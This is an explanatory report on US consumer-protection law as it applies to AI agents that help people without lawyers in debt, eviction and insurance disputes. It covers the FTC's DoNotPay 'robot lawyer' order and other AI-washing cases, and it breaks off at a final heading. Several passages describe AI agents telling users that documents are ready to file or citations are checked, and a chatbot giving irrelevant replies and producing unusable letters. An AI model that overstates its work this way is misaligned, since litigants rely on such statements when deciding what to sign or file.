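# Overstated competence claims for AI agents that act for people in legal disputes

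## AI agents as legal helpers for people without a lawyer

People in American civil disputes over debts, housing or benefits often have no lawyer. The Constitution guarantees poor defendants a free lawyer in serious criminal cases but not in most civil cases, so a tenant facing eviction has to pay for a lawyer, find a charity that can take the case, or manage alone. A growing number of people without a lawyer now use artificial intelligence, either a general chatbot such as ChatGPT or a product sold specifically for legal problems.

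An AI agent is an AI system that answers questions and also takes steps towards a user's goal, such as drafting, filing, sending or negotiating. FinRegLab (2026), a research group in Washington, makes a similar distinction for household finance, where it expects tools that "deliver and execute on individually tailored advice". American law already allows such an agent to make commitments for its user. Consumer Reports' *Students at Carnegie Mellon University Present Agentic AI Concept* points out that under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute that nearly every state has adopted, an electronic agent can form a contract for a person who has not looked at the terms.

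Legal self-help is far older than software. Markovich (2026), in *When technology & regulation clash*, traces it from *Every Man His Own Lawyer*, a popular guide of the 1800s, through a 1960s bestseller on avoiding probate, to LegalZoom, which began selling automated legal documents online in 2001. Unlike a book, an AI agent can respond to one person's facts, which matters in law. Bednarz, Byram and colleagues (2026), in *Prosecutorial Guidance and Non-Prosecution Policies*, a toolkit for state regulators, separate legal information from legal advice. Explaining what a motion to dismiss is counts as information, which anyone may give, but telling a particular tenant to file one because the landlord broke the lease counts as advice, which states generally reserve to lawyers. They concede that the line is blurry, and a chatbot can cross it within a single paragraph.

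### What the systems do

The simplest task is answering questions. Courtroom5, founded by two women who had each been through a civil case without a lawyer, launched a free app inside ChatGPT on 17 September 2026. According to Ebron (2026), in *Courtroom5 Launches ChatGPT Enterprise Plugin to Help People Facing Court*, a user describes the problem in ordinary words, and the app lists legal claims that may apply, names the court that handles them and suggests first steps. A calculator works out the deadlines that follow from an event, such as the arrival of court papers, but at launch it covered only the 15 states with the most civil litigation. People already in a case can ask which two or three things matter most at that stage. The app does not cover criminal cases, immigration or bankruptcy.

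SoloSuit handles the paperwork in debt cases. The defendant supplies the details, which the company estimates takes about 15 minutes, and SoloSuit drafts the "answer", the document in which a defendant responds to the lawsuit. A lawyer reviews the draft, and the company files it with the court, usually by mail. SoloSuit's head of engineering warns readers against using AI alone for this job and says lawyer review is the safeguard that makes it reliable. That may well be right, but the company sells lawyer review as part of its service.

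Negotiation services differ in how much they do for the user. SoloSuit will pass an offer to the debt collector, but the user enters the amount. According to the review site ConsumerAffairs, SoloSuit charges up to 19% of the original debt if the two sides settle. Kikoff (2025), which mainly helps people build credit, announced a voice agent that talks to collectors itself and bargains for better terms. Kikoff offers the service to all its users at no extra charge, starting with one eligible debt each.

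Products for other disputes are also moving from writing text to taking actions. Counterforce Health, a North Carolina startup, writes appeals when health insurers refuse to pay. Its voice agent, Maxwell, is meant to phone the insurer to follow up on the appeal, but staff and volunteers were still fixing faults when CityView published *Counterforce Health, an NC-based company, uses AI to fight health insurance denials*. Bednarz and colleagues ask regulators to consider future tools that would write a user's questions for a witness at trial or help during exchanges with the judge.

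### Who relies on them

More than 75% of civil cases in US state courts involve at least one self-represented litigant (a party without a lawyer, also called "pro se"), according to Bednarz and colleagues. Companies sometimes overstate this figure. Ebron writes that nearly 80% of people in civil court represent themselves, but the 75% is a share of cases, not people. It includes cases where only one side lacks a lawyer, such as a tenant facing a landlord who has one.

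Bednarz and colleagues also report that 66% of the US population had at least one legal problem over four years, and that people resolved only 49% of those problems. American lawyers would each have to do more than 900 hours of unpaid work a year, up from an average of 30, to give some help to every household that needs it. Over 100 million people are in what researchers call the "missing middle", with too much income to qualify for legal aid and too little to afford a lawyer. Markovich writes that 92% of Americans with a legal problem do not get the help they need, but others usually quote that figure for low-income households alone.

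It is harder to say how many people without a lawyer use AI for legal help. About half of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026). On legal problems in particular, Artificial Lawyer's *1/4 of Young People Use AI For Their Legal Needs* (2026) reports on a British survey of over 3,200 people by the charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab. In that survey, 26% of those aged 18 to 24 had turned to AI when they had a legal problem, compared with 10% of those aged 55 to 64. People who used AI asked it to explain jargon, draft complaints and check what their lawyers had told them, and also asked for reassurance.

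Debt collection best shows the typical user's position because data are available. *How Paperwork Prevents Consumers From Participating in Lawsuits* (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2026) found that in California, 2.3% of people facing a debt suit have a lawyer and about 5.5% file an answer. Filing an answer costs at least $225, and requesting a fee waiver requires another form, which may ask about income, bank accounts and the value of the family car. When people do not answer, 56% of cases end in a default judgment, a ruling against a party who did not respond in time.

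Tenants facing eviction are at a similar disadvantage, even where the law tries to correct it. New York City has promised free lawyers to low-income tenants since 2017, yet up to half of them still come to court without one, according to a legal aid lawyer's remarks reported in The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork*. Health insurers on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces refused 20% of claims in 2023, according to Axios' *RTP startup uses AI to fight health insurance denials* (2025), and fewer than 1% of the people they refused tried to appeal, according to PBS News Hour's *How patients are using AI to fight denied insurance claims* (2025). Public benefits claims and immigration cases are the other usual examples. In immigration court, people can be deported if they lose, and they may bring a lawyer but have no general right to one at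 public expense.

These users are vulnerable partly because they have little money and partly because legal papers arrive when they already have trouble with rent or wages. Many do not recognise that their problem is a legal one. Those who do must write in a form that takes training, and *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of federal civil cases, treats the effort of drafting as part of the threshold between having a grievance and bringing a lawsuit. A tool that produces a passable document in minutes removes much of that effort, but it does not improve the person's ability to judge the document. The reduced effort helps explain why AI-detection software now flags over 18% of self-represented filings.

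### Why a contested case is different

Someone who gets a poor travel plan from a chatbot will usually notice and can ask again, but in a lawsuit the opposing party gains from mistakes. Under the federal rules and those of most states, an allegation that the defendant fails to deny counts as admitted, and some defences are lost if the first response leaves them out. If an AI system drafts a fluent answer to a suit over an old debt but omits the defence that the collector sued too late, the collector's lawyer has no duty to mention it, and the judge, who has to stay neutral, may not mention it either.

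People can also lose their rights by missing a deadline, however strong their case. Most states give a defendant 14 to 30 days to respond to a lawsuit. Upsolve's *Can I Settle a Debt After a Lawsuit Has Been Filed?* warns that negotiating does not extend the deadline, so a collector can discuss a settlement and take a default judgment in the meantime. An agent could therefore negotiate well and still leave its user worse off, if the user took the friendly phone calls to mean that the lawsuit was being handled. Changing court rules could remove some of this danger without any AI. Four states let defendants in all debt cases appear in court instead of filing an answer, and a model cited by Pew Charitable Trusts projects that such a rule would bring 5,000 to 12,400 more Californians to court.

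The results are also hard to undo. After a default judgment in California, the creditor can take up to 20% of the debtor's weekly pay. A settlement can be even harder to undo, since the person has signed away the claim. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes the case of Graciela Dela Torre, who settled a disability claim with an insurer in January 2024 and wanted to reopen it a year later. By the insurer's account, her lawyer told her that the release she had signed ruled this out, and she then turned to ChatGPT.

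An agent's user usually cannot tell good work from bad, or cannot tell in time. Even the outcome is a poor guide, because people lose strong cases and win weak ones, and those who lose by default may never hear what a defence would have achieved. Wimmer writes in *How To Win a Debt a Lawsuit Against a Debt Collector* that most US debt suits end in default and that defendants could have won many of them. Agreements also hide errors. Pew Charitable Trusts sampled 400 debt cases from Missouri and Connecticut that ended in an agreement. Seven of the Connecticut defendants said they owed the money but lived on a fixed income, probably of a kind that creditors cannot take. Six of the seven agreed to pay anyway, between $10 and $100 a month, and probably thought the case had ended rather well.

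Successes are no easier to interpret. Ubergizmo's *AI And Human Lawyers Team Up To Win Debt Dispute* (June 2026) reported that an HR consultant had won a dispute over £7,000 in an English court with the help of an AI platform. Sellers (2026), in *She skipped the lawyer, used AI, and won her case. Now what?*, covers what appears to be the same case and contrasts a $2.65 AI letter with the other side's solicitor and barrister. The two headlines conflict on whether human lawyers helped win the case, which anyone using the win to advertise an AI agent would need to know.

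### Who can act against a provider

No single authority oversees these products. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforces Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. It has already used that power against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer". State attorneys general enforce similar state laws. State supreme courts decide who may practise law, and mostly leave daily enforcement to bar associations (lawyers' professional bodies) or to disciplinary offices that the courts set up. These bodies rely mainly on the ban on the unauthorised practice of law (UPL), which is doing legal work reserved to licensed people. Each state defines UPL differently, and most treat it as both a crime and a civil wrong.

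Private plaintiffs can also sue, even if they did not use the tool themselves. In March 2026 Dela Torre's opponent, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in federal court in Illinois, alleging, among other things, that OpenAI practised law without a licence.

### Two kinds of claim

A capability claim is any statement, express or implied, about what a product can do or how well it does it. The familiar kind comes from the company. Ebron's announcement promotes Courtroom5's paid service as "doing the research, drafting, and arguing that attorneys do", while a notice at the foot of the same page warns that Courtroom5 "is no substitute for a lawyer". A regulator can compare the two statements and ask what an ordinary reader would conclude from them.

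The agent itself also makes claims about its work. A chatbot may tell a user that a motion is ready to file, that the case is strong, or that it has checked the citations. A deadline calculator implies that every date it gives is correct. Nobody at the company approved each of these statements, and perhaps nobody there ever saw them. They differ from user to user, and they reach users as they decide whether to sign or file. An investigator can collect advertisements from a website, but needs conversation records or test accounts to find out what an agent tells people about its own work. A company could also remove every overstated claim from its marketing while its agent continued to make them.

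### Where opinions divide

There are five competing views on how to govern these agents. One is to regulate only what companies claim, so that they can sell any agent as long as they describe it truthfully and have evidence for their claims. This works to the extent that false beliefs cause the harm, but it does little for people who buy a mediocre tool that was advertised modestly. Supporters of licensing respond that people who cannot judge legal work need someone to check the helper beforehand, as states do with lawyers.

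Others would leave people free to use the tools. They compare an AI agent with the help its users would otherwise have had, which for most Californians in debt court is none. A middle group would allow AI legal help under conditions, such as a lawyer's involvement or a bar on high-risk matters. This approach works only if the conditions change what providers and users do. A final group would make providers pay for the losses they cause. Such claims are hard to prove, because a user who lost has to show that the case was winnable and that the agent's error lost it.

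Much of the disagreement is about facts. People disagree about how well these systems do legal work, and whether to compare them with a lawyer, a legal-aid worker or no help at all. They also disagree about what users believe after reading a disclaimer and then spending an hour with a chatbot that sounds confident. Other disputes are about whether the documents help the people who file them, and how much they burden the opponent and the judge. There is also the question of what evidence a company should have before it tells someone with a court date that its product can do a lawyer's job.

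## The case for policing what companies claim

Policing what companies claim requires less of lawmakers than the other four views do, because it relies on existing advertising law. Companies don't need permission to enter the market, and regulators act only against those whose claims are false or unsupported.

Some of the best short arguments for this view come from the FTC's case against DoNotPay, the "robot lawyer" company. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, wrote that the FTC was holding AI companies to the standards of honesty that apply in every industry, not regulating AI as such. Ferguson, who later became the FTC's chairman, refused to endorse the State Bar of California's allegation that DoNotPay had practised law without a licence. He doubted that the public would gain from aggressive enforcement of "lawyers' monopoly on legal services"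 against a company that built a system that gave accurate legal advice, or honestly advertised one that did less. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, joined by the chair at the time, Lina Khan, added that honest firms struggle to win customers from firms that exaggerate, so removing the exaggeration helps companies with good products as well as buyers.

Markovich goes further in *From UPL to consumer protection, a framework for tech-enabled legal services* (2026), proposing to keep licensing rules for people who represent others in court and to judge software by whether it misleads users, performs as advertised and causes demonstrable harm. Markovich, who runs the Justice Technology Association, a trade group for companies in this market, reads Ferguson's statement as a sign that federal policy is moving this way. That probably reads too much into it,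 because Ferguson was writing as one commissioner of five and the FTC does not enforce state licensing laws.

Policing claims has unusually wide support. All five FTC commissioners voted for the DoNotPay case. Keith Fentonmiller attacks the FTC's July 2026 proposal on chatbot accuracy in Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026), but he still thinks Ferguson was right to hold DoNotPay to account. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy think tank, counts the case among the settled uses of Section 5.

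### The deception test

Section 5 forbids deceptive practices without defining them. The FTC (1983) defined deception with a three-step test in its *Policy Statement on Deception*, a letter to Congress that two commissioners opposed.

The FTC first looks for a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead, and it does not have to find that anyone was misled. The words of an express claim establish its meaning. For an implied claim, the FTC considers the whole advertisement, including which phrases appear next to each other. A Listerine label, for example, put "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" just before a line about colds and sore throats, and the FTC concluded that the label presented the mouthwash as a remedy for colds. By the same reasoning, an app that promises "court-ready documents" beside a testimonial from someone who won may imply that its documents win cases.

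Implied claims are harder to prove than express ones. When the FTC cannot tell from an advertisement alone how buyers will understand it, it needs outside evidence such as a survey. The FTC once dismissed a complaint against a seller of unmarked craft goods in Alaska because its staff had not shown that buyers assumed the goods were handmade by Alaska Natives.

The FTC next asks how a reasonable consumer would understand the claim. It does not protect people from every misunderstanding, and its standard example is the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But a practice can be deceptive even if it misleads only "a significant minority of reasonable consumers", and if an advertisement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the company is liable for the false one.

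When a company aims its claims at a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would respond. Its examples are children, the elderly and the terminally ill, who may be especially open to exaggerated promises of a cure. It also judges a drug advertisement for doctors by what doctors know. The list is open, and people facing a lawsuit without a lawyer seem a natural addition. In support of the rule, the FTC cites a 1977 Supreme Court decision on lawyers' advertising, in which the Court wrote that whether an advertisement misleads "requires consideration of the legal sophistication of its audience". If a company marketed a "robot lawyer" to tenants facing eviction, the FTC would ask what the phrase means to them, even if a lawyer might not take it seriously.

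This step also limits what disclaimers can do. Readers may see only the headline, so accurate text further down does not necessarily correct a false one. The FTC warns that fine print and routine disclaimers may not cure a misleading message. A company therefore takes a risk if it advertises a lawyer's work and then says at the foot of the page that it is no substitute for a lawyer.

A company can still escape liability if its claim is "puffery", an exaggeration that ordinary buyers do not take seriously. But the FTC rejected that defence for a television antenna that its seller called an "electronic miracle", because the phrase, set among the seller's other exaggerated claims, would make buyers readier to believe that the antenna was better than others. The FTC is also slower to act against cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge, because their sellers depend on repeat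 business. Legal help may be cheap when software supplies it, but most people seldom need it and few can judge its quality. By the FTC's reasoning, the market will do less to keep sellers of legal help honest.

Finally, the claim must be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or do. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and usually presumes the same of claims about a product's purpose, effectiveness or cost. It treats material deception as an injury, because people would have chosen differently without it. For legal products, this means the FTC has to show that the claim would influence a buyer, but not that a better document would have won anyone's case.

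### Evidence before the claim

In a 1972 case against the drug company Pfizer, the FTC announced that an advertising claim without a reasonable basis breaks the law "[w]hether or not the claim [was] true", according to *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a law journal article on the decision. The evidence a company must already have when it makes a claim is called substantiation.

The reasoning is that anyone who makes a factual claim about a product also implies having grounds for it. If a company says that its app drafts valid legal documents and has never checked, then its customers have a false belief about the checking, even if the documents later turn out to be fine. The FTC restated the rule in a policy that it attached to a 1984 decision. An advertiser who writes "tests prove" must have tests that prove it. For claims that mention no particular kind of support, the FTC asks what would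 count as a reasonable basis, and it weighs six factors:

- the type of claim
- the product
- the consequences if the claim is false
- the benefits if the claim is true
- the cost of developing the evidence
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable

These factors conflict for legal agents. A false claim can lead to a default judgment, which is a reason to require strong evidence. But a true claim can bring help to people who would otherwise have none, and if the standard were too expensive to meet, only the largest companies could afford to make one. Paying lawyers to grade a sample of documents costs far less than a drug trial. The last factor is hard to apply because lawyers have no agreed way of scoring one another's advice.

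The rule also makes a regulator's work much easier, because showing that a legal product does not work would require the FTC to test it across many kinds of case in many states. Under the rule, the FTC can instead ask the company, usually in a private letter, for the evidence it had when the advertisement ran, and have experts judge whether that evidence was enough to support the claim. Evidence the company gathers later does not remove its liability, although the FTC may decide not to pursue a claim that this evidence shows to be true.

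The rule burdens some honest companies. A small charity with an excellent tool cannot advertise how good it is until it has paid for proof, but it can still offer the tool with a plain description of what it does.

### The "robot lawyer"

DoNotPay began selling general memberships in 2019, and at one point charged $36 every two months. The FTC's *Complaint* describes a service that offered help with consumer problems, such as passport photos and rebates, and with legal ones, such as defamation letters, divorce settlements, restraining orders and small claims. DoNotPay called itself "the world's first robot lawyer" and said users could sue anyone at the press of a button. Its chief executive talked about replacing a $200 billion legal industry with AI.

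Its website also displayed a quotation, credited to the *Los Angeles Times*, that compared the robot's abilities favourably with those of human lawyers. A high-school student had written it for a section of the newspaper's website where young people post their own work.

The detailed promises mattered more than the slogans. DoNotPay warned people against "iffy" templates and offered an "ironclad" demand letter tailored to their case. It promised defamation letters that cited the relevant state law, and a script to read at a small claims hearing. It told assault victims that they could sue alone, but that it was easier to have DoNotPay's expertise "to avoid complications".

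According to the FTC, a person who chose to sue over an assault had to supply only a short phrase about what had happened. The chatbot then asked for any further questions or concerns, and answered every reply with the same irrelevant message about updating their profile. It produced a half-page letter containing the phrase, a demand for money and a warning that a lawsuit could be costly. Such a letter probably could not have dealt with time limits or the choice of court, the complications a lawyer would look for first. Subscribers complained that the service had not asked for relevant facts and had produced documents they could not use.

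DoNotPay's service combined a language-processing model, chatbot software and a connection to OpenAI's ChatGPT, none of which had been trained on a full and current collection of American law. The company had publicly compared the service with a human lawyer but had not tested whether its legal features worked like one. Its staff had not checked the quality of most of the documents and advice, and it had not hired any lawyers to do so.

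A second product claim could be refuted without an expert. DoNotPay offered to check a small business's website for hundreds of violations of federal and state law using only the owner's email address, and suggested that unresolved problems could cost $125,000 in legal fees. The FTC alleged that the tool did not perform this check. It also alleged that DoNotPay had advertised features that members could not get, including a customised residential lease.

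The State Bar of California opened an investigation into DoNotPay in November 2021, and in January 2022 the company's chief executive promised to drop the phrase "world's first robot lawyer". In June 2023 the Bar sent a cease-and-desist notice, and DoNotPay replied the same day that it had removed the phrase from its website and related social media. FTC staff found the phrase on DoNotPay's TikTok account that August and in the Apple and Google app stores in November.

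The FTC charged that DoNotPay's claim to operate like a human lawyer was false, misleading or unsubstantiated, and that its claims about the website check and the missing features were false. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and told SiliconANGLE (2024) that it was "pleased to have worked constructively with the FTC". Because of the settlement, no judge decided whether "robot lawyer" was a factual claim or puffery.

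### What the order requires

The FTC announced the settlement in September 2024, took public comments, and issued the final consent order (a settlement that binds a company's future conduct) on 14 January 2025. The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars DoNotPay from claiming that a product operates like a human lawyer unless the claim is not misleading and the company has "competent and reliable evidence" for it. The same conditions apply to any claim about how well a product performs, and to every professional service that DoNotPay might sell online, from accounting to medicine.

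The definition of "competent and reliable evidence" allows tests, studies, analyses or other evidence, but these must draw on the expertise of professionals in the field, which for a legal product means people who understand legal work. Qualified people must carry out and evaluate the work objectively, using methods that the profession generally accepts as accurate. The evidence must also be sufficient by the field's standards, and DoNotPay must consider it alongside everything else that is known. Reports from satisfied customers would presumably not be enough, and neither would one good test if four others had gone badly.

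To support this, the order requires DoNotPay to keep the evidence behind each claim for five years after last making it, along with any test, complaint or other material in its possession that casts doubt on the claim. FTC staff may pose as customers to check on the company. The order lasts 20 years, or longer if the government goes to court over a violation.

DoNotPay also had to pay $193,000 and email everyone who had first subscribed between 2021 and 2023. When the FTC (2024) announced the settlement, it described this email as a warning about the limits of the legal features, but the text it prescribed says less than that. It tells customers that the FTC considers some of the advertising false and unsupported, and that DoNotPay will not repeat the claims without proof. It offers no refund and does not suggest that anyone who signed a lease or custody agreement from the service have a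 lawyer review it.

### What the FTC refused to add

Two advocacy groups supported the settlement but wanted more from it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked the FTC to make DoNotPay warn users that its legal advice might be inaccurate and explain how its AI worked by documenting the system's limitations, training data and validation (EPIC, 2024). The Center for AI and Digital Policy pointed out that DoNotPay was still selling AI services. It asked for audits before launch and throughout a product's life, and for independent evaluations from the developer of the underlying model. Both groups wanted limits on the personal data the company could collect.

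The FTC (2025) declined all of this in letters to the two groups. It reasoned that the case was about overstated abilities, so the remedy should stop DoNotPay from overstating them. The order already called for evidence before any claim about performance, so the FTC saw no need to require testing or audits separately. It answered the point about data by saying that the relief fitted the allegations in the complaint. Another commenter wanted a criminal penalty, which the FTC has no power to impose.

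The FTC's reply on audits is only partly convincing. The order requires evidence only if DoNotPay makes a claim, while an audit would apply whether it made one or not. DoNotPay could comply with the order by commissioning a serious test of its letters, or by removing the claims from its website and selling the same letters. The FTC's position fits the theory that the wrong was the deception, but the Center's request makes sense only if the product was also part of the problem.

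The FTC might have had a wider remedy with a wider complaint. Section 5 forbids unfair practices as well as deceptive ones, and the 1983 statement gives an example from home insulation. Buyers could not protect themselves from poor insulation because there was no standard way to measure it, so the FTC made a rule that set a test method and required sellers to disclose the result. People who buy legal software are in much the same position. But a similar rule would need a good measure of legal work, and it would give up one of the main attractions of policing claims, which is that it requires no new rules.

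### Slow action and small sums

Under the FTC's order, DoNotPay had 180 days to email its former customers. Someone who subscribed in January 2021 could therefore have waited four and a half years, until July 2025, to learn that the FTC doubted the advertising. The deadline to respond to a lawsuit is a matter of weeks, so the order came much too late for anyone who had relied on DoNotPay in one.

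The licensing body was also slow, which weakens that argument for licensing. California's Bar took 19 months from opening its investigation to sending its notice, and the claims continued after the notice. Enforcement against one company may also make others more careful, but it is difficult to know how much from one case.

The limited compensation is a more serious weakness. At $36 every two months, $193,000 equals just under 900 one-year memberships. The order lets the FTC use the payment for refunds and send anything left over to the Treasury, but a refund would cover only the subscription fee, not the losses from a failed claim or a bad contract. Ferguson wrote that relying on DoNotPay's filings "could have ruinous consequences". The FTC (2025) reports that its actions led to more than $339 million in refunds in 2024. Yet even a full refund of an $18-a-month subscription is small compared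 with losing a home because of a mistake. Users cannot sue under the FTC Act themselves, although state consumer laws often let them sue.

### Bad products with modest advertising

A law about claims can sometimes reach a poor product that a company describes modestly, though the most common objection is that it cannot. Under the 1983 statement, offering a product for sale implies that it is fit for its purpose, and a seller who stays silent about its unfitness deceives the buyer. A company that sells a tool for answering debt lawsuits therefore makes a claim about it even if the sales page doesn't praise it. If the tool regularly omits the defence that the debt is too old, the FTC could argue that the company deceived its customers.

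This case would be harder to win than the one against DoNotPay. The FTC might need evidence of what buyers expected, as it did with the Alaskan crafts, and would have to decide how many errors make a legal document unfit. A fluent five-page answer that misses one defence in ten is harder to condemn than a half-page letter that ignores the customer's answers, and it is the kind of failure to expect as these systems improve. The argument is weaker still for a general chatbot, which its maker sells for everything from recipes to homework.

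An agent's statements to its own user are another difficulty, but long-standing FTC doctrine helps with them. The FTC has long treated salespeople's spoken statements as claims, and it generally treats an expert's opinion as a statement of fact. It also regards a claim as material if it affects what customers do after they have bought the product. Volkswagen once faced an FTC complaint for giving car owners inaccurate instructions on fitting an oil filter. An agent that tells a tenant that a form is ready to file, or that the deadline is Friday, is giving similar instructions, and the tenant is likely to follow them. In the DoNotPay case, however, the FTC based its charges on the advertisements. It used the chatbot's replies to show that the advertising was wrong, and did not charge the company over anything the chatbot had told a subscriber about a document.

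## The record of enforcement against exaggerated AI products

Lawyers use the term "AI-washing" for selling a product on AI abilities that it lacks or that the company has never tested. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, counts 13 such cases that the FTC filed between 2024 and May 2026. DoNotPay appears to be the only one about legal help, so the others apply to legal agents mainly by analogy. Most of the companies settled, so the accounts below largely describe allegations that no court has tested.

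### Accuracy figures

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI system had written a text, and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. According to Mufarrige (2026), in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, the tool was right only 53.2% of the time in testing on non-academic writing, which is little better than a coin toss. Mufarrige, who runs the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, said that Workado claimed to have developed the tool on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the model could effectively classify only academic text.

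A legal agent could fail in the same way. A company might advertise its system's high score on bar exam questions to tenants with a hearing in a county housing court. Even if the score is genuine, those tenants could learn little from it about how well the system would handle their cases, because an exam question supplies the relevant facts, while a tenant has to work out which facts matter.

The FTC proposed its order against Workado in April 2025, according to Law360's *FTC Requires Co. To Cease Inaccurate AI Detection Claims* (2025), and made it final that August. Workado had to stop making accuracy claims it could not support, but it paid nothing.

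Texas brought a similar case under its own consumer law. In September 2024 the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. A hallucination is a plausible statement that an AI system has made up. Paxton's office concluded that the figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals about the software's safety. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It agreed that for five years it would either explain what any such figure means and how it was calculated, or have an independent auditor check the claim.

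The precise-sounding rate depended on what Pieces counted as severe. If a legal app advertised serious mistakes in only one document in 1,000, customers would need to know whether a missing defence counted as serious.

### Products without the advertised AI

Cox Media Group sold small businesses an "Active Listening" service. It told them that AI would pick up relevant conversations from people's smart devices and use them to target advertisements in a chosen area, and that those people had consented. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and that Cox and two smaller marketing firms instead bought email lists from data brokers and resold them at a large markup.

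The FTC also charged the two smaller firms with supplying the marketing material that misled Cox's customers. This could matter for legal agents because companies often sell software through other businesses. If a developer gave a debt-relief firm sales copy describing the agent as equal to a lawyer, the FTC could pursue the developer as well as the firm.

In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when the software completed effectively none of them and contract workers in the Philippines did the work by hand. The case was criminal, and it fell outside consumer law because the alleged victims were investors.

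Customers of a legal service might be better off with a person doing the work, particularly a lawyer. But customers who think only software is reading their file may disclose things they would not tell a stranger, and the hidden worker may not be licensed to give legal advice.

### Promises of income

FBA Machine told customers that AI-powered software would help them run online shops with a guaranteed income. The FTC alleged that the company and its owner, Bratislav Rozenfeld, defrauded customers of more than $15 million (DiResta, 2026, *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*).

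Air AI sold "conversational AI" to entrepreneurs and small businesses, claiming it could replace human customer service staff. The FTC sued in August 2025, alleging that buyers did not make the promised profits or even recover what they had paid, and that the company misrepresented its refund guarantees.

Growth Cave's claims about its software for running online courses come closest to those that companies make for AI agents. The company said the software would "automate nearly 100% of the process" of setting up and operating a course. DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving “AI-washing”* (2026) reports that, according to the FTC's complaint, customers still had to upload their own advertisements, set appointments and enter the messages for potential buyers.

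An exaggerated claim of automation could do much more damage in a lawsuit. Suppose a company advertises that its app handles a debt case from start to finish, but the defendant still has to print, sign and post the answer. A defendant who believes the advertisement may do nothing more and lose by default, even if the app drafted the answer perfectly.

### What the companies had to pay

Five of the settlements compare as follows.

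| Company | Claim | Allegation | Judgment or agreed sum | Payable | Main conduct terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workado | 98.3% accurate at detecting AI text | 53.2% on non-academic text | None | Nothing | No accuracy claims without evidence |
| Pieces Technologies (Texas) | Severe hallucinations in fewer than 1 in 100,000 cases | Figure probably inaccurate | None | Nothing | Explain accuracy figures or hire an independent auditor |
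| Cox Media Group and two marketing firms | AI listens to conversations to target advertisements | Firms resold email lists | $930,000 | $930,000 | No misrepresentations about features, voice data, consent or geographic targeting |
| FBA Machine | Guaranteed income from shops using AI software | Promised earnings never arrived | $15.7 million | Part; the rest suspended for inability to pay | Permanent ban on selling business opportunities |
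| Air AI | AI can replace customer service staff and earn buyers large sums | Buyers lost money; refund promises false | $18 million | $50,000 | Ban on selling business opportunities; no earnings claims without evidence |

Air AI has to pay about 28 cents for every $100 of its judgment. By the time the FTC wins a case, the company has often spent its customers' money. The FTC commonly suspends a judgment when the defendant cannot pay it, and can demand the full sum if the defendant has lied about its finances. The bans may do more good, since they stop the owners from selling the same kind of scheme again, but DoNotPay's order does not include one.

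The FTC also has limited power to obtain money. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency could not use its usual route into federal court to recover customers' losses. When a company has broken only Section 5, the FTC must now win an order in its own administrative proceedings and then sue in federal court. DLA Piper points out that the FTC would have faced this longer route in the Cox case if the companies had not settled. Companies can use the longer route as leverage to bargain for a smaller payment.

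The FTC can go straight to court for money when a company breaks certain rules or statutes. One is the Business Opportunity Rule, which covers sellers of money-making ventures, so the agency is better placed to recover money in cases like FBA Machine and Air AI. No comparable rule covers the quality of legal software. However, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act requires companies to disclose the terms of online subscriptions and get the customer's consent. According to Mufarrige, the FTC used it to win more than $1.5 billion for consumers in a case against Amazon. A legal app that hid its renewal terms could therefore owe its customers more than one that sold them useless documents.

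Other remedies don't depend on the company's ability to pay. The FTC's settlement with Evolv Technologies over claims about its AI weapons scanners required the company to let certain schools cancel their contracts. For legal products, an equivalent would be a prompt warning to everyone with an open case.

### Rytr and the change of policy

Rytr sells an AI writing service whose uses included generating consumer reviews. In 2024 the FTC alleged that Rytr had given its subscribers the means to deceive the public, and that offering a service that could generate large numbers of reviews without regard for accuracy was unfair. Rytr settled by agreeing not to sell any service for writing reviews. Ferguson and Holyoak, the two Republican commissioners who had supported the DoNotPay case, dissented.

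In July 2025 the Trump administration told the FTC in its AI Action Plan to review past orders and seek changes to any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The FTC, now chaired by Ferguson, reopened the Rytr case and set aside the order on 22 December 2025. It reasoned that the complaint had not alleged that Rytr wrote deceptive marketing itself, sold an inherently deceptive product, or knew or had reason to know that its users would break the law. Mufarrige added that the unfairness charge did not show likely injury or account for the benefits of AI.

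The policy change did not alter how the FTC treats claims about competence. DiResta, a lawyer at Holland & Knight, describes a "dual approach", in which the FTC brings fewer cases about what AI products can do but still pursues companies that lie about their products' abilities. Workado's order became final under Ferguson, and the FTC brought the Air AI and Cox cases after the policy changed.

The change makes it less likely that the FTC would treat a poor legal agent as an unfair product regardless of its advertising. Such a case would still be stronger than the one against Rytr. Rytr's critics feared that its users would deceive other people, whereas a bad legal agent harms its own user, and a default judgment is easy to document. But the FTC would have to weigh that harm against the benefit to people who would otherwise have no help, and Ferguson has expressed sympathy for companies that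 offer an alternative to lawyers.

### A draft policy on errors

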